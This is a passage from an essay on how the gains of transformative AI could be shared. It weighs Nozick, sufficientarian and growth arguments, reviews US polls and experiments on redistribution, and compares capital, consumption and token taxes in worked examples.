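Weinzierl's argument is therefore more convincing if legitimacy means acceptance by people who are well informed and free to object. The argument alone doesn't show whether they would demand a floor, a limit or equal shares, but surveys and experiments can help answer that question.

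### The owner's entitlement

Robert Nozick rejected the idea of judging a distribution by its shape. *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains his alternative, which makes justice depend on how people came to own things:

1. People are entitled to what they acquire justly from unowned nature, receive through just transfers, or get back after an injustice.
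2. The owners of transformative AI could acquire their machines in these ways.
3. If they do, a government has no right to take their income to produce a distribution it prefers.

Nozick's most famous example is about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Suppose a society has the distribution you think is just, and a million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play. He now has $250,000 more, and nobody has done anything wrong. Nozick argued that a government could keep the original distribution only by constantly interfering with people's choices.

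*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contains a version of the Chamberlain example set in an AI economy, though it was not written as one. In the scenario, everyone receives $50,000 a year and investments briefly grow a thousandfold annually. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later, while friends who spent theirs have only the next $50,000. A government committed to equal shares would have to take most of the saver's fortune, but one committed to a floor would not have to do anything, because everyone still receives the payment. The Chamberlain example is therefore a stronger objection to equality, and to tight limits, than to a floor.

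Nozick also opposed the taxes that would pay for a floor: "Seizing the results of someone's labor is equivalent to seizing hours from him". This comparison is weaker when machines do the work. A tax on the owner's 955 takes hours of labour only if the owner once worked to buy the first machines. But Nozick could still use his first argument, since a fair purchase gives an owner rights over a machine whether or not anyone works on it.

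Rawls replied that people acquire property under rules that already include taxes. If everyone knows the tax rate in advance, the government breaks no promise by collecting the tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds on Nozick's behalf that economies change unpredictably and the rules would have to change with them. Transformative AI would be a very large change of this kind, so Rawls's reply works best if governments announce the rules before investors commit their money.

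Even Nozick's theory includes something like a minimum standard of living. Following John Locke, he held that taking things from nature must not leave others worse off overall. But he compared their situation with life in a world where nobody owns natural resources, not with their previous wage. If the nine workers could get 3 each by farming unowned land, they would have no complaint about receiving 5, even though they once earned 6. If automation left them with 2, they could claim compensation. Mack (2022), in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, mentions that another philosopher has defended a more demanding version of this condition.

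Nozick's theory also allows for sharing in two other cases. Mack reports Hillel Steiner's point that Nozick's arguments apply to patterns of distribution a government keeps enforcing, not to a single initial division of resources. They would therefore not rule out giving everyone an equal share of things nobody owns yet, such as minerals in space. And if companies trained their AI systems on material they had no right to use, Nozick's own principles would require them to put this right.

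### Having enough

Sufficientarians think it matters whether people have enough, not how they compare with one another. In *On Inequality* (2015), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt writes that "what is morally important is that each should have enough." If everyone did, he argues, it would be of no special concern that some people had more.

This view supports a floor but rejects the other two aims. It may also imply that no policy is needed, because if AI makes goods extremely cheap, even a person with a tiny share of income might have enough.

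That could happen, but growth alone doesn't guarantee it. If output rose from 1,000 to 10,000 and all the extra went to the owner, the workers would still have 5 each. Growth would make it easier to help them, though. Guaranteeing everyone at least 50 would take 41% of output in the smaller economy and 4% in the larger one. The Astral Codex Ten post suggests that a very small amount of redistribution, together with private charity, might let even the poor live like kings.

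*Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* argues that sufficientarians such as Frankfurt are wrong to treat inequality as irrelevant, and points to two decades of research by economists, epidemiologists and others on subjects such as health and social trust. Frankfurt could accept any harm that this research establishes and still deny that inequality is bad in itself. If a large gap makes people ill, he could say the problem is that they don't have enough health. But he would then have a practical reason to favour limiting the gap. A large gap might also have new consequences. A comment in the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018) warns that advanced AI could extend lives and so remove death as a force that redistributes power.

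Utilitarians and sufficientarians may come closer together as an economy gets richer, but not if utility is logarithmic. In that case, if every income grew a hundredfold, dividing income equally would still raise well-being by exactly as much as before. If utility levels off faster, for example if it equals minus one divided by income, the gain would be only a hundredth as large. Whether inequality still matters in a world of abundance depends partly on how quickly people run out of important things to buy.

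### Slower growth

Another argument against sharing is that it would hurt the people it is meant to help. Heavy taxes slow growth by reducing investment, and over many years faster growth could do more for the poor than any transfer.

The argument is sound if the growth is large enough and the poor receive some of it. Suppose the ten-person economy grows at 10% a year without redistribution and 8% with it. Workers together receive 5% of output in the first case and 30% in the second. After 30 years, each worker receives 97 without redistribution and 335 with it. Workers would be better off without redistribution only after about 98 years. If redistribution cut growth to 5%, that would take about 39 years. If labour's share without redistribution kept falling towards zero, it might never happen.

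Weinzierl considers the loss of investment a minor concern in a world of abundance, as long as people remain in control of AI. That seems right for people who already have plenty, but less convincing for future generations, who might lose the medicines or discoveries that faster growth would have brought. Slower change may also have benefits. In the GovAI seminar, the economist William Gale said that technology could advance too quickly for society, because workers have time to find new jobs when old ones disappear gradually.

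The growth argument is strongest against equal shares, which require the highest taxes. It is compatible with a modest floor and with any tax that raises money without discouraging much investment. Rawls's difference principle already accounts for it, since the principle supports redistribution only until slower growth begins to hurt the worst off.

### Status and purpose

Income may be the wrong thing to worry about. If people mainly need to feel useful and respected, a monthly payment could leave them comfortable but miserable. The Astral Codex Ten post quotes an essay from the blog No Set Gauge that imagines the future as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". In that future, everyone lives well, but AI does everything important, and a person's rank depends on what their family did before AI arrived.

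Weinzierl has a similar concern. He doubts that a large basic income would be enough to help societies adapt to a world where most people don't work. He would consider heavily subsidising work instead, including activities that mean a lot to people but are unpaid today. This might help, but people could find it hard to take pride in a job that a machine would do better and that exists only because of a subsidy.

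Income still matters. A person with an income of 5 has fewer ways to find a purpose than a person with an income of 50, who can travel, study or start a theatre company. On this argument, an income floor may not be enough, but that is no reason to think it is unnecessary.

Worries about status may even support going beyond a floor. Altman told the seminar that the human desire for status is unlimited. If status depends on having more than other people, doubling everyone's income won't satisfy that desire, but narrowing the gap between rich and poor might make money less important to status. However, people can also compete for status through sport, art or reputation. The Astral Codex Ten post suggests that in a very rich world the remaining inequality might mostly concern prestige goods, such as ancient artefacts, and that this probably wouldn't be especially harmful.

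How people receive their income could matter as well. Rawls preferred widespread ownership of productive property to a welfare state because he thought it gave people a more secure basis for self-respect. Altman's advice in the seminar was to "make everybody an owner".

### Whether premise 4 needs a contested theory

The arguments support the three aims to different degrees:

| Argument | A floor | A limit | Equal shares |
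|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing marginal utility | Strong support | Some support | Only if sharing costs little |
| Choice behind a veil | Strong support | Only against gaps that don't help the worst off | No |
| Common contribution | If the inherited part is large | No | Of that part only |
| Shared risk | If the compensation is large | No | Equal payments, not equal incomes |
| Legitimacy | Probably | If people reject large gaps | If people insist on them |
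| Entitlement | A very low one | No | No |
| Sufficiency | Strong support | Only to prevent other harms | No |
| Growth | If it costs little growth | Little support | No |
| Status and purpose | Useful but insufficient | If status depends on wealth | Unclear |

Premise 4 depends on very little moral theory if "little" means too little to live well. Utilitarians, Rawls and Frankfurt disagree about why poverty matters, but all would object to leaving nine people destitute while one has 955. Nozick can also agree that destitution is bad for the nine, while denying that a government may tax the owner to relieve it. Premise 4 concerns only whether the outcome conflicts with human interests, so his objection is to the remedy, not the premise. Answering him requires a further premise, that governments may tax owners for this purpose. Most governments already act on that premise, but Nozick would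 say that this doesn't make it true.

If "little" means only far less than the owners have, the premise is much more controversial. Frankfurt would reject it, as would anyone who thinks a fair process can justify any result. Its defenders would have to adopt something like Rawls's idea of reciprocity, or show that large gaps cause other harms, such as ill health or concentrated political power. The distinction matters because wages could rise under transformative AI even as labour's share of income collapsed. If each worker earned 60 instead of 5, the first version of the premise might not apply.

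Most of these theories therefore support a floor, but they agree less about a high one. Sufficientarians would stop raising it when everyone had enough, while utilitarians would continue until the lost output outweighed the benefit. In the ten-person economy, they could easily agree on a floor of 20, which costs 13.5% of output, and still disagree about 50. As the economy grows, a floor of 50 costs less and people have fewer reasons to refuse it.

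## What people choose when asked how gains should be shared

Premise 4 refers to "human interests or values". Whether an outcome conflicts with people's values is partly a factual question, and researchers have studied it using opinion polls and games in which people choose the rules that decide their own pay.

### Half the stock of AI companies

In July 2026, news outlets reported that nearly seven in ten Americans wanted the public to own half of the big AI companies. The figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which polled 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 and weighted their answers to match the population. All respondents read about a senator's proposal to "require artificial intelligence companies to transfer 50% of their stock" to a fund that the American public would own. A random half also read that the senator was Bernie Sanders.

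| Answer | Senator unnamed (849 people) | Sanders named (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Total support for the proposal was 69% without Sanders's name and 64% with it, a gap that chance alone could produce in groups of this size. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a larger drop among Republicans, from 59% without the name to 48% with it. Without the name, 82% of Democrats and 77% of independents supported the proposal.

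Most supporters chose "somewhat", and the question gave them little information. It didn't mention that each American could receive more than $1,000 a year under Sanders's bill, as reported in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026). It also left out the critics' warning, reported in TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*, that the transfer would discourage investment and drive AI development abroad. Nobody knows how the 69% would change if people heard both.

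### Similar ideas in other words

In the same month, International Business Times' *Trump Administration Is Taking Ownership In Private Companies* (2026) reported that almost half of Americans thought it was a bad idea for the government to take partial ownership of American companies. A public fund holding half of an AI company's stock would be quite similar. But this question covered all companies and named the government as the owner, at a time when the Trump administration was already buying stakes. Any of these differences could have lowered support, and only a randomised comparison like Verasight's could separate their effects.

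Support also depends on what the money is for. Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling group, found that 74% of voters would support a tax on AI companies to fund job training, 70% to expand unemployment insurance, and 59% to fund a universal basic income.

Measured support is even lower when people choose from a list. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults selected whichever of seven policies they wanted. A tax on AI companies and data centres, paid out as a dividend to all Americans, came first with 39.9%, just ahead of free retraining at 37.3%. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. People who didn't select the dividend don't necessarily oppose it, so a majority could still support it in a yes-or-no question. But the result suggests that many people find sharing AI wealth acceptable without considering it a priority.

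Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents think everyone should benefit directly from the wealth AI companies generate. Independents were the least supportive group here, but far more supportive than Republicans in the stock-transfer poll. Opinions on such unfamiliar policies are probably not very settled. Most groups preferred a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, while the youngest adults leaned towards public ownership stakes and investment in retraining.

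### If AI did almost all the work

These polls concern today's AI companies, not the world with TAI that premise 4 is about. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the most popular answer to who should own the machines was every citizen, in equal shares. Even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Broad sharing was also more popular than private ownership among Trump voters.

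The same people preferred a guaranteed job to a universal basic income. Young people and non-voters were the keenest on having time to pursue their own interests, but even among them, fewer than 30% saw having that time as a good thing. This supports Weinzierl's worry that a large basic income would not be enough. People may want both an equal share of the machines and work that matters, and TAI could provide the share more easily than the work.

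### Questions that mention a cost

Most polls let people support every goal without choosing between them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Since people rated each goal separately, the answers don't show how much innovation they would give up to protect workers.

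Another Blue Rose poll did make people choose between helping workers, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit", and giving companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls this a false choice. The criticism is fair, since the only drawback of helping workers in the question is a limit on company profits. Someone who thought that limiting profits would slow growth, and so hurt workers, had no suitable answer.

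ITIF also objects that the poll treated an economy "rigged for the elite" as an established fact and then presented 64% agreement as confirmation. This objection is weaker, because the question also offered the statement that things are mostly fair and hard work pays off, which 26% chose (Blue Rose Research, 2026).

Surveys test trade-offs better when people hear both sides before answering. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey of 79 economic policies, also run with Blue Rose. People read very short arguments for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it. Majorities supported 61 of the 79 policies, including 31 of the 48 that mentioned AI and 30 of the 31 that didn't. The two groups contain different policies, so this doesn't prove that mentioning AI reduces support, but there is no sign that it guarantees support.

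Retraining and other labour-market policies were clearly more popular than taxes, income support or public ownership. But retraining would be almost useless under TAI, because there would be very few jobs to train for. CSAIP warns that a popular policy may not be effective.

### A rule designed to win votes

Unlike poll respondents, participants in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) voted on rules that affected what they earned. Groups of four played an online game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of 10 or fewer. Players chose how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

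Suppose the rich player puts in 4 of 10 coins, while three poor players have 2 coins each and put in both. The fund grows from 10 to 16. Three standard rules would divide it as follows, and the last column gives the share of votes that the AI-designed rule won against each of them, over all the starting amounts:

| Rule | Basis of payment | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets | Votes for the AI's rule |
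|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | Coins put in | 6.4 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins put in | 1.9 | 4.7 | 54.5% |

Each standard rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they put in, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encourages people to contribute but preserves the initial gap. The liberal egalitarian rule encouraged poor players to contribute more, but not rich ones, who can easily get back less than they put in. If player $i$ starts with $e_i$ coins and puts in $c_i$, and all the players together put in $C$, this rule pays:

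$$y_i = 1.6\,C \times \frac{c_i/e_i}{\sum_j c_j/e_j}$$

To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to develop a rule that won as many of the imitation players' votes as possible. This rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. The researchers tested it on 2,508 new people, who played under it and one rival rule, then voted for which to play under again.

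The AI's rule beat all three rivals overall. When the starting amounts were most unequal, however, it won 47.4% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, too close to 50% to show which rule people preferred. The researchers also trained 61 former players to divide the fund and paid them £2 per vote, but 63.3% of a new group preferred the AI's rule.

Another rival rule was trained on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, it gave most of the payout to the three poorer ones. The rich player soon stopped contributing, so everyone had less to share, and 57.2% of people preferred the original AI rule.

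The experiment shows that people can prefer a rule that reduces inequality, rewards effort and keeps the rich contributing, after seeing how it affects their own earnings. But the stakes were at most £8, and players received their coins by chance, so nobody could claim to have earned a larger share. The rule also requires everyone to have something to contribute. Under TAI, a person with no capital and no work to sell would start with nothing, so $c_i/e_i$ would be zero divided by zero. Somebody would have to decide whether to treat that person as a full contributor or a free rider, and the votes don't settle this because every player had at least 2 coins.

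### Choosing before knowing who benefits

The players knew whether they were rich or poor when they voted. Other experiments hide this, as in Rawls's veil of ignorance. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes experiments in which small groups agreed on a principle for distributing income before members learned which income they would receive. Most groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a floor. Hardly any chose Rawls's own principle of making the worst position as good as possible.

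Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, applied the method to AI. Participants played a harvesting game in which some players had better land than others, and chose whether an AI assistant should help the players who would harvest the most or those who were worst off. People who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

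These results are compatible because Weidinger and colleagues did not offer a floor as an option. Both suggest that people who can't favour themselves want protection for those at the bottom, which fits premise 4 if "little" means too little to live well. They provide less evidence about how people view large gaps above a floor. Such experiments can show how ignorance of one's position affects a choice, but not that a choice made in ignorance is fairer. Nozick would object that the veil hides how people came to own things, which he considered the most important fact.

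### Whether learning about automation changes opinions

In three survey experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines*, Zhang (2019) gave some American workers information about automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs but did not change their views on welfare policy. If people want redistribution because they fear losing their jobs to machines, their support for it should have grown.

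These experiments are old, and AI has become a much more prominent issue since. In Verasight's June survey, 72% of adults agreed that AI would lead to fewer job opportunities. Many of the same people support sharing AI wealth, but this doesn't show that one belief causes the other, since both could come from a general distrust of large companies. Unlike an ordinary poll, Zhang's design can test for a cause, but it measures only the effect of reading some information, and losing a job might change people's minds much more.

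### From majorities to human values

A majority can want something unjust. In the ten-person economy after automation, equal shares would give everyone 100. Six people could instead vote to divide the whole 1,000 among themselves, which would give them about 167 each and leave the other four with nothing. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their own method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, and suggest adding protections like those that minorities have in law.

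Majorities can also be wrong about facts. Someone might support a high tax on AI companies because they believe it would not affect investment, then change their mind, though not their values, on learning that companies had stopped building data centres. An AI system that treated the first answer as a human value would be following a mistaken prediction about economics.

Because answers depend so much on wording, a single percentage is a poor measure of what people value. A preference is more likely to reflect a lasting value if people keep it when the question is reworded, when they hear arguments against it and when their own position changes. The wish for AI's gains to reach most people passes this test fairly well. Support for any particular tax or fund does worse, but Premise 4 requires only the wish for broad sharing.

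Social alignment, as Korinek and Balwit define it, is more demanding because it depends on near-universal agreement. Even 69% falls well short of that, and three in ten people opposed the stock transfer. Fewer than one in ten wanted policymakers to do nothing about AI, but the rest disagreed about what to do, and some wanted to ban it.

These polls also cover only Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. The fund in the stock-transfer question would belong to the American public, so even its supporters did not say whether anyone else should have a share.

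## Taxing capital, AI use or consumption to pay everyone an income

Premise 5 is that only institutions that reach capital income can change who is left with little. Taxes are the obvious institution to try first because governments already collect them. How much they could do under TAI depends on what governments tax, how people react and how governments spend the revenue.

In the ten-person economy after automation, the owner receives 950 from capital, and all ten people earn a wage of 5. Suppose the government takes 30% of the capital income, which is 285, and pays everyone an equal share of 28.5. If investment doesn't change, the result is:

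| | Before the tax | After the tax and payment |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine workers | 5 | 33.5 |
| The owner | 955 | 698.5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The workers have almost seven times as much as before, and the owner is still about 21 times as rich as any of them.

A 30% tax on wages would achieve nothing here. Everyone would pay 1.5 and get 1.5 back. Wages differ in a real economy, so taxing them does redistribute income, but only within labour's share of it. Korinek and Lockwood work out the most that a tax on labour could raise, as a fraction of output:

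$$\frac{R_{\max}}{Y} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is labour's share of income, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay after tax. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when labour earns 60% of income, but less than 5% when labour earns 5%. The formula holds the amount of capital fixed.

The limit can shrink relative to the economy without falling in absolute terms. In the ten-person economy, it rises from about 46 before automation to about 49 afterwards, while the economy grows tenfold. Governments that rely on taxing work would therefore lose much of their power to redistribute, even if their revenue held up. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood's (2026) summary of their work for policymakers.

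### Measuring what a tax does

To compare taxes, Growiec and colleagues divide each person's income by the average income and calculate the variance of the results. For $N$ people with incomes $y_i$ and an average of $\bar{y}$:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\frac{y_i}{\bar{y}} - 1\right)^2$$

The measure is zero when everyone has the same income. In the ten-person economy it is 8.12 after automation. If nearly all income comes from capital, and the government taxes capital at a rate $\tau$ and shares the revenue equally, inequality falls to:

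$$V_{\text{after}} = (1-\tau)^2\, V_{\text{before}}$$

A 30% tax therefore roughly halves the measure, from 8.12 to 3.98. Growiec and colleagues call a tax of nearly 100% "fully automated luxury communism", after a 2019 book by Aaron Bastani. Under such a tax, however, a few people would still own the machines.

They also state that a UBI alone, ignoring the tax that pays for it, leaves inequality unchanged. This is true of the plain variance of incomes but not of their own measure. If two people have incomes of 1 and 3, the average is 2, their relative incomes are 0.5 and 1.5, and the measure is 0.25. If each receives 2 more, their incomes are 3 and 5, the average is 4, and the measure drops to 0.0625, because the gap is still 2 but is smaller relative to their incomes. They acknowledge in a footnote that other measures, such as the Gini coefficient, would be "slightly affected", but in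 this example the Gini coefficient halves.

The mistake hides how much of the reduction comes from the payment. If the government collected the 285 from the owner and burned it, the measure would fall only from 8.12 to 7.79. Sharing out the money produces the rest of the fall, to 3.98. Correcting the mistake doesn't change the ranking of taxes, because the policies compared all return their revenue as equal payments. Growiec and colleagues note that a capital tax would reduce inequality less if it paid for wage subsidies instead, and would increase it if it paid for subsidies to AI.

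### Which taxes would still work under full automation

| Tax, with the revenue shared equally | Long-run effect on income inequality under TAI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, including compute and robots | Strong | Machines receive nearly all income |
| Permits to build compute and robots | Strong | They work like a capital tax paid in advance |
| Consumption | Weaker | The tax doesn't single out capital |
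| Energy or land | Weaker and less certain | Machines need both, but owners may earn little from them |
| AI use | None | AI software's share of income vanishes |

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, countries cap the total production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and use the revenue to pay for a "Citizen's Dividend". For example, a data centre that costs 100 to build and earns 12 a year would be worth 240 to investors who require a 5% return, so they would pay up to 140 for a permit. If it earned only 6 a year, they would pay up to 20. Because companies pay before they build, they have less opportunity to hide the income later.

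Growiec and colleagues treat the permits as equivalent to a capital tax combined with a UBI. The equivalence isn't complete, because a cap also limits the number of machines, which limits growth in their model. A tight cap could therefore raise the dividend's share of the economy while making the economy smaller.

A tax on AI use is often called a token tax, after the small chunks of text that language models process and that companies charge for. In the short run it might reduce inequality even more than a capital tax at the same rate, because fewer people own AI services than own capital. But it raises money only if AI software earns something. Suppose software accounts for 100 of the owner's 950. A 30% tax on that 100 pays everyone 3. If competition and a shortage of chips reduce the 100 to 10, the same tax pays everyone 0.3. The tax would still raise some money if AI software and machines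 grew at the same rate, since software's share would then settle above zero.

Energy and land are attractive to tax because energy is easy to meter and land can't move abroad. But Growiec and colleagues leave both out of their model and rank these taxes by analogy with the capital tax. Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, because at a higher rate nobody would want to own them. If resources earned 5% of total income, the tax could raise at most 50 in the ten-person economy, or 5 per person, which would leave each worker with only 10.

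### Taxes that slow automation and taxes that don't

Some people want to tax AI to protect jobs, not only to pay for a UBI. A general tax on profits is a poor way to protect jobs because it doesn't change which tasks are profitable to automate, just as it doesn't change a monopolist's price. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proves this for a model in which companies automate more than is good for them collectively. In that model, a UBI doesn't change how much they automate either. By contrast, if automating a task would add 10 to a company's profit, a charge of 15 for each automated task would make automating it unprofitable.

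If the aim is to share income and not to preserve jobs, it is an advantage that a profit tax leaves automation alone. A charge on automation works against itself as a source of money, because the more it discourages automation, the less there is to tax. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, simulated this in an economy that still has workers:

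| Tax per unit of automation | Amount of automation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.526 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.393 | 0.039 |
| 0.20 | 0.284 | 0.057 |
| 0.589 | 0 | 0 |

Even at a rate of 0.20, the revenue equals only about 6% of household spending. The simulation uses a deliberately pessimistic case in which automation harms most households, so they gain when the tax prevents automation. But a government that had promised a UBI funded by this tax would have the least money for it when the tax protected the most jobs.

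### The case for taxing consumption first

Korinek and Lockwood reach nearly the opposite ranking for the period when AI does most of the work but people still consume what it produces. They would tax consumption first, and the normal return to capital only if consumption taxes could go no higher.

Their reason is that a steady consumption tax doesn't reduce the return on saving. Suppose an owner can spend 100 today or invest it at 10% a year. With a 25% consumption tax, the 100 buys goods worth 80 today, or the 110 buys goods worth 88 next year, so waiting still gets the owner 10% more. If the government instead takes half of all capital income, waiting gets the owner only 5% more. Over 20 years, the 100 would grow to 673 without the capital income tax but only 265 with it, so the 50% tax works like a 61% tax on anything the owner buys 20 years from now. This gives people a reason to save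 less and build fewer machines.

Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government that taxes the normal return to capital could make some people better off and no one worse off by switching to a consumption tax. In an economy without labour, a high enough consumption tax would bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as the government wanted, without reducing investment. If the ten people spent all their income, a consumption tax of about 43% would take 30 of every 100 they spent. Each worker would consume 33.5 and the owner 698.5, the same as with the 30% capital tax. With a 900% consumption tax, each worker would consume 90.5 and the owner 185.5.

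This may sound too good to be true, and there is a catch. The tax is so efficient because it reduces the value of wealth that people already have. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate $\tau_C$ has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing capital, both at the rate:

$$\tau^* = \frac{\tau_C}{1+\tau_C}$$

A 43% consumption tax is therefore equivalent to taking 30% of everybody's existing capital once. Korinek and Lockwood consider an open one-time tax on capital impractical, because owners could call it expropriation and would fear that the government might do it again. An unexpected consumption tax is less visible, but it raises much the same moral objection, and Nozick would presumably still oppose it.

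Consumption taxes also have practical limits. If they were very high, people would buy on the black market or do more for themselves, like washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5% just to replace all its current tax revenue, before funding a large UBI. When a government can't raise its consumption tax further, they recommend also placing some tax on the normal return to capital. A small tax on capital redistributes income with almost no loss of efficiency, but the loss grows as the rate rises.

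Poor people usually spend a larger share of their income than rich people, so a consumption tax can fall more heavily on them. An equal payment to everyone more than offsets this in the ten-person economy. In their policy summary, Korinek and Lockwood also suggest a progressive version, in which people pay tax on their income minus what they save, at rates that rise with their spending.

### Two kinds of token tax

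The same summary favours token taxes, which Growiec and colleagues rank last, but the two groups mean different taxes. Growiec and colleagues mean a tax on what AI software earns, while Korinek and Lockwood mean a sales tax on AI services that consumers buy, with businesses exempt. The price of a chatbot's answer has to cover chips and electricity as well as software, so a sales tax could still raise money even if the software itself earned nothing.

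The exemption for businesses matters because taxes on intermediate goods compound. If three companies in a supply chain each pass on a 10% tax on the full value of what they sell, the final price rises by 33%. For similar reasons, Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing compute or robots at this stage, which they say would be "like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Korinek serves unpaid on an advisory council at Anthropic, a company that would benefit from low taxes on compute. The article discloses this and says the company had no input. The argument also follows from standard tax theory that predates the company by decades.

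### What divides the two papers

The 43% consumption tax and the 30% capital tax have the same effect only if everyone spends everything they have. Suppose the workers do, but the owner normally invests 700 and spends 255. The owner keeps investing 700 under the consumption tax, but invests less than that under the capital tax, because they invest the same fraction of a smaller income.

| | Each worker consumes | The owner consumes | Investment |
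|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 5 | 255 | 700 |
| 43% consumption tax | 12.5 | 187.5 | 700 |
| 30% capital tax | 33.5 | 186.5 | 512 |

The owner gives up almost the same amount of consumption in both cases. The workers do much better under the capital tax because it also moves 188 from building machines to supporting people. No consumption tax could match this while the owner invested 700, because that would leave only 300 for ten people to consume, or 30 each.

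The workers' gain comes with slower growth. If the machines are worth 5,000 and never wear out, investing 700 a year makes the economy grow by 14%, and investing 512 makes it grow by about 10%. If everything else grows in proportion, workers under the consumption tax would start with 12.5 instead of 33.5 and would be better off only after about 29 years, though people born later might be glad of the faster growth.

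Growiec and colleagues favour the capital tax partly because they don't count the resulting loss of growth. Korinek and Lockwood do count it, because they add up everyone's well-being over all future years in a model where people save less when the return on saving falls. Neither approach is wrong, but a government would need to know both how quickly a tax helps and how much it reduces growth.

Albrecht shares Korinek and Lockwood's worry about investment. He argues that international cooperation could stop owners from moving their capital to a country with lower taxes, but couldn't stop them from spending their money on consumption instead of building more machines.

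The papers also differ on whether the owner's wealth ever turns into human consumption. The consumption tax works in Korinek and Lockwood's model because owners or their heirs eventually spend what they save and pay the tax then. An owner who reinvests nearly everything forever never pays most of the tax. Growiec and colleagues mention this problem, as do Korinek and Lockwood, who change their advice for this case. Their disagreement over the tax therefore applies only to the period after AI has taken over most work and before its output stops reaching human consumers. Nobody knows how long that period would last or whether it would happen.

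Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would not discourage saving under full automation. They still prefer a progressive tax on capital, because the consumption tax would let ownership of the machines, and with it political power, become ever more concentrated. They admit that their tax would slow growth more than capital taxes do today, since growth under full automation would depend on how much people save. They also distrust a progressive consumption tax, because rich people could put off spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate.

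They recommend taxing large inheritances especially heavily, which would reduce the conflict with growth. About half of what people leave behind is money they meant to spend but didn't live long enough to use, so taxing it should discourage saving less than other capital taxes would.

Premise 5 is therefore right that a government can't do much under TAI by taxing wages. But the premise holds only if "reach capital income" includes taxing that income when its owners spend it. A consumption tax can help without taxing capital itself, at least as long as the owners consume a good part of what their machines produce.

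### When AI keeps what it produces

Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which AI systems own all the capital and use part of the output for their own purposes, such as building more infrastructure. The same model could describe a few very rich humans who already have everything they want and reinvest the rest. Consumption taxes would raise almost nothing in either case, so the government has to tax capital directly.

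They compare this to harvesting a growing tree. Taking more now leaves a smaller tree to harvest later. Let $K_t$ be the capital that an AI system has in year $t$, $A$ what each unit of capital becomes after a year, $d$ the part the system uses for its own purposes, and $\tau$ the tax rate. Human consumption $c_t$ and the next year's capital are:

$$c_t = \tau(A-d)K_t, \qquad K_{t+1} = (1-\tau)(A-d)K_t$$

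If people's utility is the logarithm of what they consume, the best tax rate is:

$$\tau^* = 1-\beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the discount factor, which measures how much people value utility next year compared with this year. With the commonly used value of 0.96, the tax rate is 4%. The rate doesn't depend on how productive the AI system is. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also means that people in the future will be rich anyway, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel out.

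A 4% tax on the whole stock of capital, including the year's gains, is closer to a wealth tax than to an income tax. Suppose an AI system starts the year with 1,000 and has 1,200 at the end, after using what it wants for its own purposes. The tax takes 48, which is 24% of the year's gain of 200.

The best rate also depends on how much people mind uneven consumption over time. Korinek and Lockwood calculate a variant in which people mind it more, which strengthens the case for consuming more now if the future will be rich. With the same 20% growth, the best rate rises from 4% to about 11%. In the example, the government would collect 127 in the first year instead of 48, but the capital would grow by only 7% a year instead of 15%. After about 14 years, the 4% tax would bring in more each year.

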